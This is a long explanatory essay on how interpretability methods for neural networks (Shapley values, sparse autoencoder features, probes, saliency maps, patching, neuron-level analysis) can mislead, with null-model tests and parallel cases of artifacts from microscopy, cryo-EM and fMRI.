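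In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither the interventional nor the observational version is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using records of 25,535 Americans. The interventional version gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. The observational version did, because body mass index correlates with variables the model uses. Crediting body mass index is wrong as a description of the model, but it can help show that a model depends indirectly on something its developers left out on purpose.

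Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, they modelled loan defaults and simulated each applicant moving the highest-ranked variables to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the variables with the interventional version, so that version would be more useful to a rejected applicant. In the second, they took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The observational version ranked more of the 40 genes near the top. They had used a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the observational version spreads the credit back over the group. They got a similar benefit by training a different model that spreads the credit itself, which took seconds, while the observational calculation took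 six hours.

The leukaemia result supports the observational version for the case it tested, in which the researchers knew that the response was a sum of measured genes. But "true to the data" is a weaker standard than true of the world, and observational Shapley values can also give credit to suppressors. For example, a patient with heart failure ahead of her (*y* = 1) and an exposure of −0.3 has readings of *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = −0.3. The interventional version divides the prediction of 1 into 0.7 for the lung and 0.3 for the corner. For the observational version, if exposure follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, someone who knows only that *x*₁ = 0.7 would expect *y* to be about 0.6 on average, and someone who knows only *x*₂ would expect 0. The corner therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.2, and the lung's is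 0.8.

These distinctions often disappear in use. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 papers in business research that had used SHAP or LIME, and found that 42% of them drew conclusions about the data and not about the model. In their simulations the scores typically disagreed with the true effects, sometimes even about direction, although the data followed a simple linear rule. For SHAP, one reason is visible in the interventional formula for a linear model, which Chen and colleagues give as

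φᵢ = βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the weight and μᵢ the variable's average. If β is 2 and a person is one unit below average, the score is −2, although the variable raises the prediction. Dividing by (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) undoes this, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend it, but they found that no correction removed the problem entirely. They would use such scores only to propose hypotheses.

### SAE features chosen by correlation

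Researchers usually find interesting SAE features by ranking them by how closely their activity follows some behaviour of the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) shows that a high rank does not generally mean that a feature produces the behaviour.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, are equal on every natural input, and the model's output is *h*₂. Raising *h*₁ alone does not change the output, but regressing the output on *h*₁ gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising *h*₁ by one unit would raise the output by one. More natural inputs would not help, because "the output is *h*₁" and "the output is *h*₂" fit all of them equally well. They prove, for a broad class of models, that if an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which natural inputs do not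 vary, correlations and probes on those inputs determine neither the size nor the sign of its effect.

Researchers who have the network itself can get around this by computing the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. If an intervention changes the activations *H* by Δ(*H*), and *F* is the output, the estimated effect is the average of Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*) over the inputs. The estimate takes one backward pass per input.

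Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3.1, each with an SAE at a single layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. They set one SAE feature at a time to zero and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The gradient correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and a linear probe was correct in 17–35%. In an example they picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top feature in a correlational ranking barely changed this probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

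The comparison left out interventions with no effect and counted a prediction of zero as a miss, so the low figure for probes does not mean that they usually predict the opposite of what happens. The probe read only the last position in the text, whereas the intervention removed the feature almost everywhere. For about a third of the feature and task pairs that one method selected in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted essentially no change although the gradient showed a real one. Probes that read an average over positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall. Gradients became unreliable when the researchers pushed a feature to five times its highest observed activity. The study tested one layer per model and only language tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to networks trained on scientific data, though the mathematical argument does not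 depend on the subject.

For discovery, how much this matters depends on the claim. If the shadow feature in the radiograph network is active mostly in patients who later fall ill, that can be true whether or not the network uses the feature, and a doctor could treat the SAE simply as a way of measuring radiographs. Showing that the network uses the shadow to detect heart failure requires a gradient or an intervention. Goodfire used attribution to find the features its classifier depended on, which is the safer choice on this evidence, but interpreted them by their correlation with fragment length. Changing the length of the fragments fed to Pleiades and recording how the nine features and the classifier's output respond would test that interpretation directly.

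## Patterns created by the reading method

Feeding fragments of different lengths to Pleiades would test what its nine features respond to, but the SAE might have returned similar features from a network that had learned nothing. Researchers can check this by applying the same method to a null model, a network that holds no relevant knowledge, such as one with random weights. Any features they find there must come from the inputs, the network's design or the method itself.

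In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of BERT, a widely studied language network, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the averages varied correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 brain scan in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

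The probe probably succeeded because the sentences carried information about sentiment and the activations kept some of it, rather than by luck. Even with random weights, BERT turns each word into its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence depends on the words in it. If "dreadful" happens to produce a large number in position 7 and "superb" a small one, position 7 will tend to be higher for bad reviews, and a probe can learn this from a few hundred examples. The probe's success therefore does not show that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment. A stricter statistical threshold removes errors that come from noise, like the dead-fish result, but here more reviews would only make the false conclusion about BERT look better supported.

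### Heat maps and probes

Attribution can mislead in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image networks with random ones and found that heat maps, often called saliency maps, could still look plausible. One common formula shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by the gradient for that pixel:

score for pixel *i* = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

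A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so multiplying it by any weight gives a score of zero. On a radiograph, where air looks black and the heart white, the map will tend to show the outline of the heart even if the network has learned nothing. A cardiologist may then take the highlighted heart as a sign that the network has learned which region matters.

To be evidence about what a network learned, an attribution map must change noticeably when the network's weights change, but a map that does so may still be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images in ways that changed the explanation but not the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of model.

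A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe, on the same activations, to predict it. The network cannot have learned labels that did not exist during its training, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

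selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy and predicts arbitrary labels with 92%, its selectivity is the difference, 3 points, and much of its accuracy may come from the probe's own training rather than from what the network represents. A simpler probe that scored 90% and 60% would be less accurate but better evidence about the network, because its selectivity would be 30 points.

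Even a selective probe may find a property that the network does not use. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can detect unused properties that are simply carried over from the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at its input.

### Neurons and SAE features

Researchers usually name neurons, as they do SAE features, after the inputs that activate them most. But every neuron has such inputs, and what they have in common depends partly on which inputs the researchers search. Suppose a neuron in the radiograph network responds weakly to many kinds of bright object. Its top ten images may all show breathing tubes if researchers search images from an intensive care ward, or large hearts if they search images from a screening clinic. Naming the neuron after either would be misleading.

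In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an illusion in BERT in which single neurons seemed to encode a concept but did not. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the finding that explanations change with the dataset among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons. The obvious safeguard is to name a neuron's concept using one dataset and check the name on another, preferably including inputs that activate the neuron only moderately.

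SAEs were supposed to do better, but Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs recovered apparently interpretable components from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with random weights. One plausible explanation is that text is already sparse. A sentence contains only a handful of the many thousands of words in a vocabulary, and random layers may preserve much of that structure. An SAE can then recover something like the words. A feature that is active for "heart" and "cardiac" would be easy to name and would pass a test of whether the name fits, such as the one *Glyph*'s developers used, even if training had not produced it. Average interpretability scores for an SAE's features therefore cannot show that the network learned them.

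### Patching

Intervening on the model can also mislead, even though its effect on the output can be observed directly, because it can put the network into a state that never occurs by itself. Makelov and colleagues found in 2023 that when researchers patch a direction in the activations (copy the value along it from the run on one input into the run on another), the change can travel through pathways other than the one under study.

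Three activations in the radiograph network are enough to show the mechanism. Let *h*₁ be 1 for patients with the lung shadow and −1 for the rest, but suppose that no later layer reads it. Let *h*₂ be 0 on every real radiograph, although later layers would respond if it ever moved. Let *h*₃ be 1 with the shadow and 0 without it, and let the risk score be *h*₂ + *h*₃. The network thus detects the shadow through *h*₃ alone:

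| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the shadow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient without it | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient without it, after patching | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose researchers suspect that the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ rise together represents the shadow. The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1 for patients with the shadow and −1 for the others, so it tracks the shadow perfectly. To patch this direction in the second patient, the researchers must raise the sum from −1 to 1 while changing both activations equally, so they add 1 to each. The score rises to 1, the same as for a patient with the shadow. The researchers would be wrong about how the network works despite finding a perfect correlation and a successful intervention.

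Patching the parts separately exposes the error. Copying *h*₁ alone does nothing because no layer reads it, and copying *h*₂ alone does nothing because it is 0 for both patients. Patching both together does raise the score, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but it doesn't show how the network processes a real radiograph.

Because of redundancy, an experimenter who switches off one component at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matter. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that switching off components identified as important may leave a language model's behaviour unchanged, because other components can produce it too. They called this the hydra effect.

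### Many explanations for the same activations

Méloux and colleagues trace these failures to non-identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if perfect data would leave only one possible value for it. In statistics, this means that θ ≠ θ′ implies *P*_θ ≠ *P*_θ′, where θ is the unknown and *P*_θ is the distribution of the data it produces. If two explanations of a network predict the same activations and outputs, more measurements of that kind cannot distinguish them.

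Several explanations can fit the same data equally well for two reasons. In underspecification, the explanations agree on the recorded data but make different predictions on new data. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. For example, suppose pathways A and B can each produce the correct answer when a network is asked for the capital of France. One research group finds a circuit that contains only A, and another finds one that contains only B. Both circuits reproduce the answer, and neither group has made a measurement error.

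To make the problem precise, they define an interpretability task by its queries, the explanations it allows, and a measure of error. A query *q* might be "what happens to the output if A is switched off?". If *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that explanation *e* gives, its overall error is

*L*(*e*) = average over queries of *D*(true answer to *q*, *S*ₑ(*q*)),

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one explanation makes *L* as small as possible. Adding queries can break a tie. Switching off A alone and B alone changes nothing, but switching off both destroys the answer, which shows that the network has a spare. The cost rises quickly, however, since a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs.

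This explains rival circuits well. It seems to explain the heat maps less well because, for a given network, brightness times gradient has exactly one value at each pixel. That value is identifiable, and the error is in treating it as a sign of what the network learned. Méloux and colleagues make a similar distinction for patching, where the effect of changing a component is identifiable but the claim that a mechanism is located there is not.

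For SAEs, extra assumptions can remove much of the ambiguity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is a sum of a few features and that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs to reproduce the activations exactly. The theory also predicts that small SAEs will find the most common features and that larger ones will keep them.

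They tested this with SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. This is good evidence that SAEs do not cut up activations arbitrarily, even though SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. The matches are not evidence that training created the recurring features, because a feature that reflects which words are in the text should recur as well.

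### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a significance test. Researchers first choose a statistic *T* that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and calculate it for the trained network. They then create *B* null models and repeat the whole procedure on each, including the training of a new probe. The p-value is

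*p* = (1 + number of null models with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If a probe for the lung shadow is 81% accurate on the trained radiograph network, and probes on 3 of 99 random networks are at least as accurate, then *p* = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The 1 added to each count is the trained network itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

They applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 null models each:

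| Task | Network and data | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 IMDb sentences | Every layer did much better | No layer was distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Accuracy peaked in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, place names | Even the raw embeddings did much better | The final layers did better |

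The test was useful for parts of speech, where it removed some findings and kept others. The sentiment result is harder to interpret. With 20 random networks as null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If just one of them matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, so a layer that beat the other 19 would still miss the usual 0.05 threshold. The gap between BERT and the random networks also widened in the later layers, as one would expect if BERT does learn something about sentiment but 1,000 sentences and 20 null models are too few to establish it.

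### What a random network controls for

A random network has the same architecture, inputs and labels as the trained one, but nothing learned in training. If a pattern appears in the trained network and in none of the random ones, training probably produced it. Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. It is even lower for someone who wants to learn about the world, because networks also learn spurious correlations in training, and features for these will pass the test.

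A pattern that random networks share can still be true of the world, as with Pleiades and fragment length. When a probe on a random network predicts an outcome well, a much simpler model of the inputs would probably be enough, and a scientist may prefer that model.

Other null models test different claims. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers of Pythia-160m but kept its trained embeddings. If a probe does better on the trained network than on this null model, the trained layers add something to what the embeddings already contain about geography. Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network intact and tests whether the probe's accuracy could be due to chance. A random rotation of the activations mixes the neurons together but preserves all distances between inputs. It makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, whose weights can be rotated to match, so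 it would be a useless control for the sentiment result. But it is a good control for the claim that single neurons are meaningful, because a rotated "neuron" is an arbitrary direction.

### Whether networks are tangled

A public dispute began in October 2026 over whether single neurons are meaningful. SAEs became popular largely because of the superposition hypothesis, and much of the support for that hypothesis came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Cammarata, who had helped produce some of this evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. Cammarata coined the name microscope AI and now works at Goodfire.

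He now thinks the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, detects a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions that a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they have the V in common.

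A second example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed the most tangled, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture as well as weak tools. When he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, instead of arbitrary mixtures. This is evidence against the idea that networks must combine unrelated concepts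 in single neurons when they have too few. The original architecture still produces messy layers when he retrains it, so the tools did not create all of the disorder.

For language models he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original function gives rise to related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

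The best evidence that the tools were at fault comes from an older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network is the same and the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so either the tools or the standard for calling a neuron interpretable must have changed. A different standard could explain part of the increase. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is solid but overstated, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

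IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update. He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. He also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, but he doesn't think the exact number matters much.

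Nanda's objection matters because finding a unifying concept is also a reading method. With enough ingenuity, a person or a language model can find something in common between almost any two pictures. A proposed meaning becomes more credible if it predicts activity on new inputs, as the V shape seems to do.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make such predictions on a large scale in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, because the description "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based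 on its description. In the range of strong activity, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by only 2.9%, which supports the decision to concentrate on strong activity. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated meanings.

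Researchers outside Goodfire have also found support. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, which weakens one argument for training an SAE. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" in a prompt about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in another about the authorship of a Gospel, for the evangelist. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

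Together these results make it likely that older tools exaggerated how polysemantic neurons are, at least in language models. They do not show that superposition is absent, and the high percentages need their own null model. If agents given the same tools and instructions could find one main function for most random directions in the activations, the 90% for Qwen3-32B would reflect the agents' skill at finding themes more than any property of the model's neurons.

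## Artifacts in the history of microscopy and imaging

Biologists and neuroscientists had to tell real structures from products of their own methods long before anyone read features out of neural networks. Their mistakes lasted from a few months to decades, and philosophers still disagree about what corrected the most famous one.

### The mesosome

An electron microscope forms its image with a beam of electrons, which resolves much finer detail than light. The beam needs a vacuum and cannot pass through thick specimens, so microscopists have to prepare cells before imaging them. In the 1950s and 1960s, they usually fixed bacteria (preserved and hardened them) with osmium tetroxide, set them in resin and cut them into extremely thin slices.

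In such slices, many bacteria seemed to contain a bag of folded membrane. Chapman and Hillier described it in 1953, and Fitz-James named it the mesosome in 1960, according to the microscopist Nanne Nanninga's recollections in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). Researchers easily found purposes for it. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, thought mesosomes were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of higher organisms. Mesosomes also tended to touch the bacterium's DNA. Antoinette Ryter cut bacteria into series of slices and proposed that a mesosome splits in two and so helps separate the copies of the DNA before the cell divides.

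A second technique, freeze-fracturing, at first seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real. Microscopists freeze cells, break them open in a vacuum and study a metal replica of the broken surface. Nanninga used a form of this technique in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (1968) and still described mesosomes as parts of the cell. He later doubted them because cells frozen without any fixation had no mesosomes, while cells treated with osmium before freezing did. Conrad Woldringh, then a student in the same laboratory, recalls the same result in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*. When Nanninga presented it at conferences, he met "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility", and in a 1971 paper he softened his conclusion to a warning that chemically fixed material needed care.

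His opponents had good reason to hesitate. The nucleoid, the region that holds a bacterium's DNA, was also hard to see in unfixed frozen cells and became distinct after osmium, yet nobody doubted that bacteria have DNA. A structure that was clear after osmium but not in frozen cells could therefore be real but poorly shown by freezing, or it could be created by the osmium. To tell which, researchers had to find out what the fixative does to membranes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), various experiments showed that chemical fixatives damage membranes directly.

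Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, then looked at slices of bacteria frozen with their water still inside, without fixing, staining or drying them. They resolved the cell envelope to about 3 nanometres and concluded that mesosomes are artifacts that appear in large numbers during osmium fixation. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s, so the mistake lasted almost 30 years after the first sighting and more than ten after Nanninga's first doubts.

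Even so, the artifact can be informative. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, a study of a toxin from a bacterium that lives in insects, found that mesosome-like bodies often appeared in *Bacillus subtilis* grown with the toxin but were not conspicuous in untreated cells. Other antibacterial agents have similar effects. These bodies may be a sign of membrane damage, although healthy bacteria have no such organelle.

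### Einstein from noise

Dubochet later shared a Nobel Prize for helping to develop cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which images molecules in a thin layer of glassy ice. Cryo-EM avoids the chemical artifacts but has a statistical one. Electrons destroy proteins, so microscopists use a weak beam, which makes a picture of one molecule mostly noise. They average thousands of pictures to make the molecule visible. Because the molecules lie in different positions and orientations, a computer first has to line the pictures up, often by moving each one to where it best matches a template, a rough guess at the molecule's shape.

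In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues showed that aligning images to a reference and averaging them can reproduce the reference even when the images contain no molecule. They aligned 1,000 images of pure noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein, and the average looked like Einstein.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an image has *N* = 10,000 pixels, each a random number with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and scale the template *t* so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The match between image *x* and template is

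*c* = *t*₁*x*₁ + *t*₂*x*₂ + … + *t*_N*x*_N,

which for pure noise is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the computer tries 10,000 placements and keeps the best, *c* will be about 3.9, treating the placements as independent. Every aligned image then contains a faint copy of the template with a strength of about 3.9. The rest of the noise differs from one image to the next, so it shrinks as the number of images, *M*, grows:

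average ≈ 3.9 × *t* + noise of size √(*N*/*M*),

where size means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

| Images averaged | Strength of the template | Size of the remaining noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1 | 3.9 |

More data make the false picture clearer. Without the search for the best placement, *c* would average out to zero and the face would not appear. A common check on cryo-EM structures also fails here. Microscopists split their images in half, build a structure from each half, and use the agreement between the two structures to measure how much detail is reliable. If the same photograph of Einstein guides the alignment of both halves, his face appears in both structures.

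This possibility became a public dispute in 2013 over the spike that HIV uses to enter cells. The spike is a trimer, made of three identical units, and its structure matters for vaccine design. According to *Molecular Architectures of Trimeric SIV and HIV-1 Envelope Glycoproteins on Intact Viruses*, nobody had an atomic-resolution structure of it in any state as late as 2010, so there was little to compare a new claim with. In July 2013 Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues published a cryo-EM structure with a resolution of about 6 angstroms (0.6 nanometres), which was unusually fine for such a small and flexible molecule. That autumn the same journal published three critical letters, by Richard Henderson, Sriram Subramaniam and Marin van Heel, who saw little sign of the protein in the original pictures and argued that aligning noise to a template could have produced the structure.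 The title of Henderson's letter referred to the Einstein demonstration. Mao and colleagues rejected the criticism.

Before the end of the year, a team centred on the Scripps Research Institute published two structures of an engineered, soluble version of the spike. One came from cryo-EM at 5.8 angstroms. The other, at 4.7 angstroms, came from X-ray crystallography, which works out a structure from how a crystal scatters X-rays. The two resembled each other and differed from Mao's. The difference does not prove that Mao's group had averaged noise, because the proteins were not identical. But a later review, *Cryo-electron microscopy in the study of virus entry and infection*, reports remarkable similarities between engineered trimers and those on actual viruses, so the critics' case looks strong.

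### The salmon and the software

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity, in small blocks of the brain called voxels. The usual analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference in signal between a task and rest. A whole-brain scan with voxels 3 millimetres wide involves roughly 50,000 tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*.

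The paper by Méloux and colleagues takes its title from a dead salmon. Craig Bennett and colleagues showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. With a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest, and some of them formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. We would expect about eight such voxels by chance. A higher count is not surprising, because noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant.

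*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains that early studies commonly used an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, which is 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05, but that a typical experiment with over 100,000 tests would still produce up to 100 false voxels. Statisticians knew this well before the dead salmon study of 2009, and correction methods already existed. The study therefore exposed a common habit more than an unknown error. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

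Researchers who corrected for multiple comparisons could still reach wrong conclusions. A correction that treats every voxel as independent misses many real effects, so many groups test clusters instead. They mark every voxel that passes a lenient threshold, then test whether a connected group of marked voxels is larger than noise would produce. The result of this test depends on an assumption about how noise is correlated between nearby voxels.

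In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this assumption on scans of 499 healthy people who did no task in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if there had been a task, drew random groups of people, and counted how often the software reported at least one significant cluster. Since there was no task, every such cluster was false, and false clusters should have appeared in only 5% of analyses. Across about three million analyses with the three most common packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI), the rate reached 70% in the worst settings. The packages modelled the similarity between voxels as fading with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters arise by chance more often. A permutation test, which shuffles labels as in the radiograph example and does not need the curve, generally gave a rate close to 5%. AFNI also contained a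 programming error that went unnoticed for 15 years.

These cluster methods had been in use since the mid-1990s, so the problem went unnoticed for about 20 years. The original paper suggested that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, but the researchers later withdrew that sentence in a correction. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, instead estimated that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic setting, a first threshold of 0.01. They also tested more varied task designs in response to critics, and stood by their conclusions. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, objected that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans before the analysis, a setting that the 2016 paper had not discussed. If they are right, the 70% figure is not a fixed property of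 the three packages, though it is still worrying that the error rate depends on a setting few users think about.

### Hacking's argument

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a theory of how an instrument works is only a small part of the reason to believe what it shows. He cites the field emission microscope. Scientists first explained its pictures of ring-shaped molecules as a kind of shadow and later as a diffraction pattern, but they trusted the same pictures throughout.

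Hacking gives two main reasons to trust what a microscope shows. The first is that we can interfere with what we see. A biologist who pushes a glass needle through a cell wall under the microscope and watches fluid come out of its tip has good reason to believe that the part of the cell she injected is real. The second is that instruments that work by unrelated physical processes show the same thing. While learning microscopy, Hacking studied small dots that the electron microscope shows in blood platelets. His teacher, Richard Skaer, expected them to be artifacts. They mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them in the electron microscope, treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed the same squares under a light microscope. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. Hacking argues that it would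 be "a preposterous coincidence" if two processes with almost nothing in common repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

The way the grid is made supports a further argument. Manufacturers draw it large, in pen and ink, and shrink it photographically until it is barely visible. Every kind of microscope shows the same letters on it. We know what we made, so we know that the microscopes show it correctly. Hacking does not consider any of this conclusive. Black patches on a hot road can look like puddles from several angles and still be an illusion, and he adds that microscopy without biochemistry is blind.

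Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness, the philosophers' term for agreement between independent methods, failed in the case of the mesosome. According to the summary of his case in *Defending Robustness* (Sylvia Culp, 1994), microscopists interpreted images from a variety of preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes for 15 years before they concluded that mesosomes were artifacts. Culp replies that a fuller reading of the literature shows that the more robust body of data ended up against mesosomes, and that microscopists rightly relied on this. *Mesosomes* (Hudson, 1999) holds instead that microscopists asked whether each process that produced an image was reliable. Marcel Weber's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has proposed a way to measure how robust a body of evidence is, so Culp's criterion can't settle cases where methods conflict.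 Weber thinks that researchers simply showed by ordinary experiment that fixatives cause mesosomes.

On the mesosome, Weber and Hudson seem to be closer to the truth. Agreement between methods was poor evidence because the methods shared a step. A resin slice and a frozen replica look independent, but if the cells in both were treated with osmium, both will show the changes osmium causes. Hacking's own example has the same limit, because both of his microscopes viewed the same slice. Their agreement rules out a fault in either microscope but not damage from the slicing. The metal grid would not have helped either, since an electron microscope that shows every letter correctly will also correctly show mesosomes that osmium has made. Microscopists did learn from manipulation, though not of the kind Hacking emphasises. They changed the preparation and watched the mesosomes appear and disappear.

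The HIV case supports Hacking better because the structures that agreed came from a crystal and a frozen solution. These have much less in common than two halves of a data set that share a template, which are not independent. Manipulation can help too. Henderson recommends photographing the same molecules twice, tilting the specimen by a known angle in between, and checking that the computed orientations differ by that angle. Orientations fitted to noise will not follow the tilt.

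The salmon study shows how manipulation can give the wrong answer if used carelessly. Bennett's group switched photographs on and off, and the signal in 16 voxels appeared to follow. A biologist chooses her target before she injects it, but Bennett's analysis selected those voxels from thousands afterwards, because they had appeared to follow the photographs. A second scan of the fish would probably have picked out different voxels. Hacking's argument therefore requires the target to be fixed in advance, a condition he takes for granted because his examples involve structures that people can point to.

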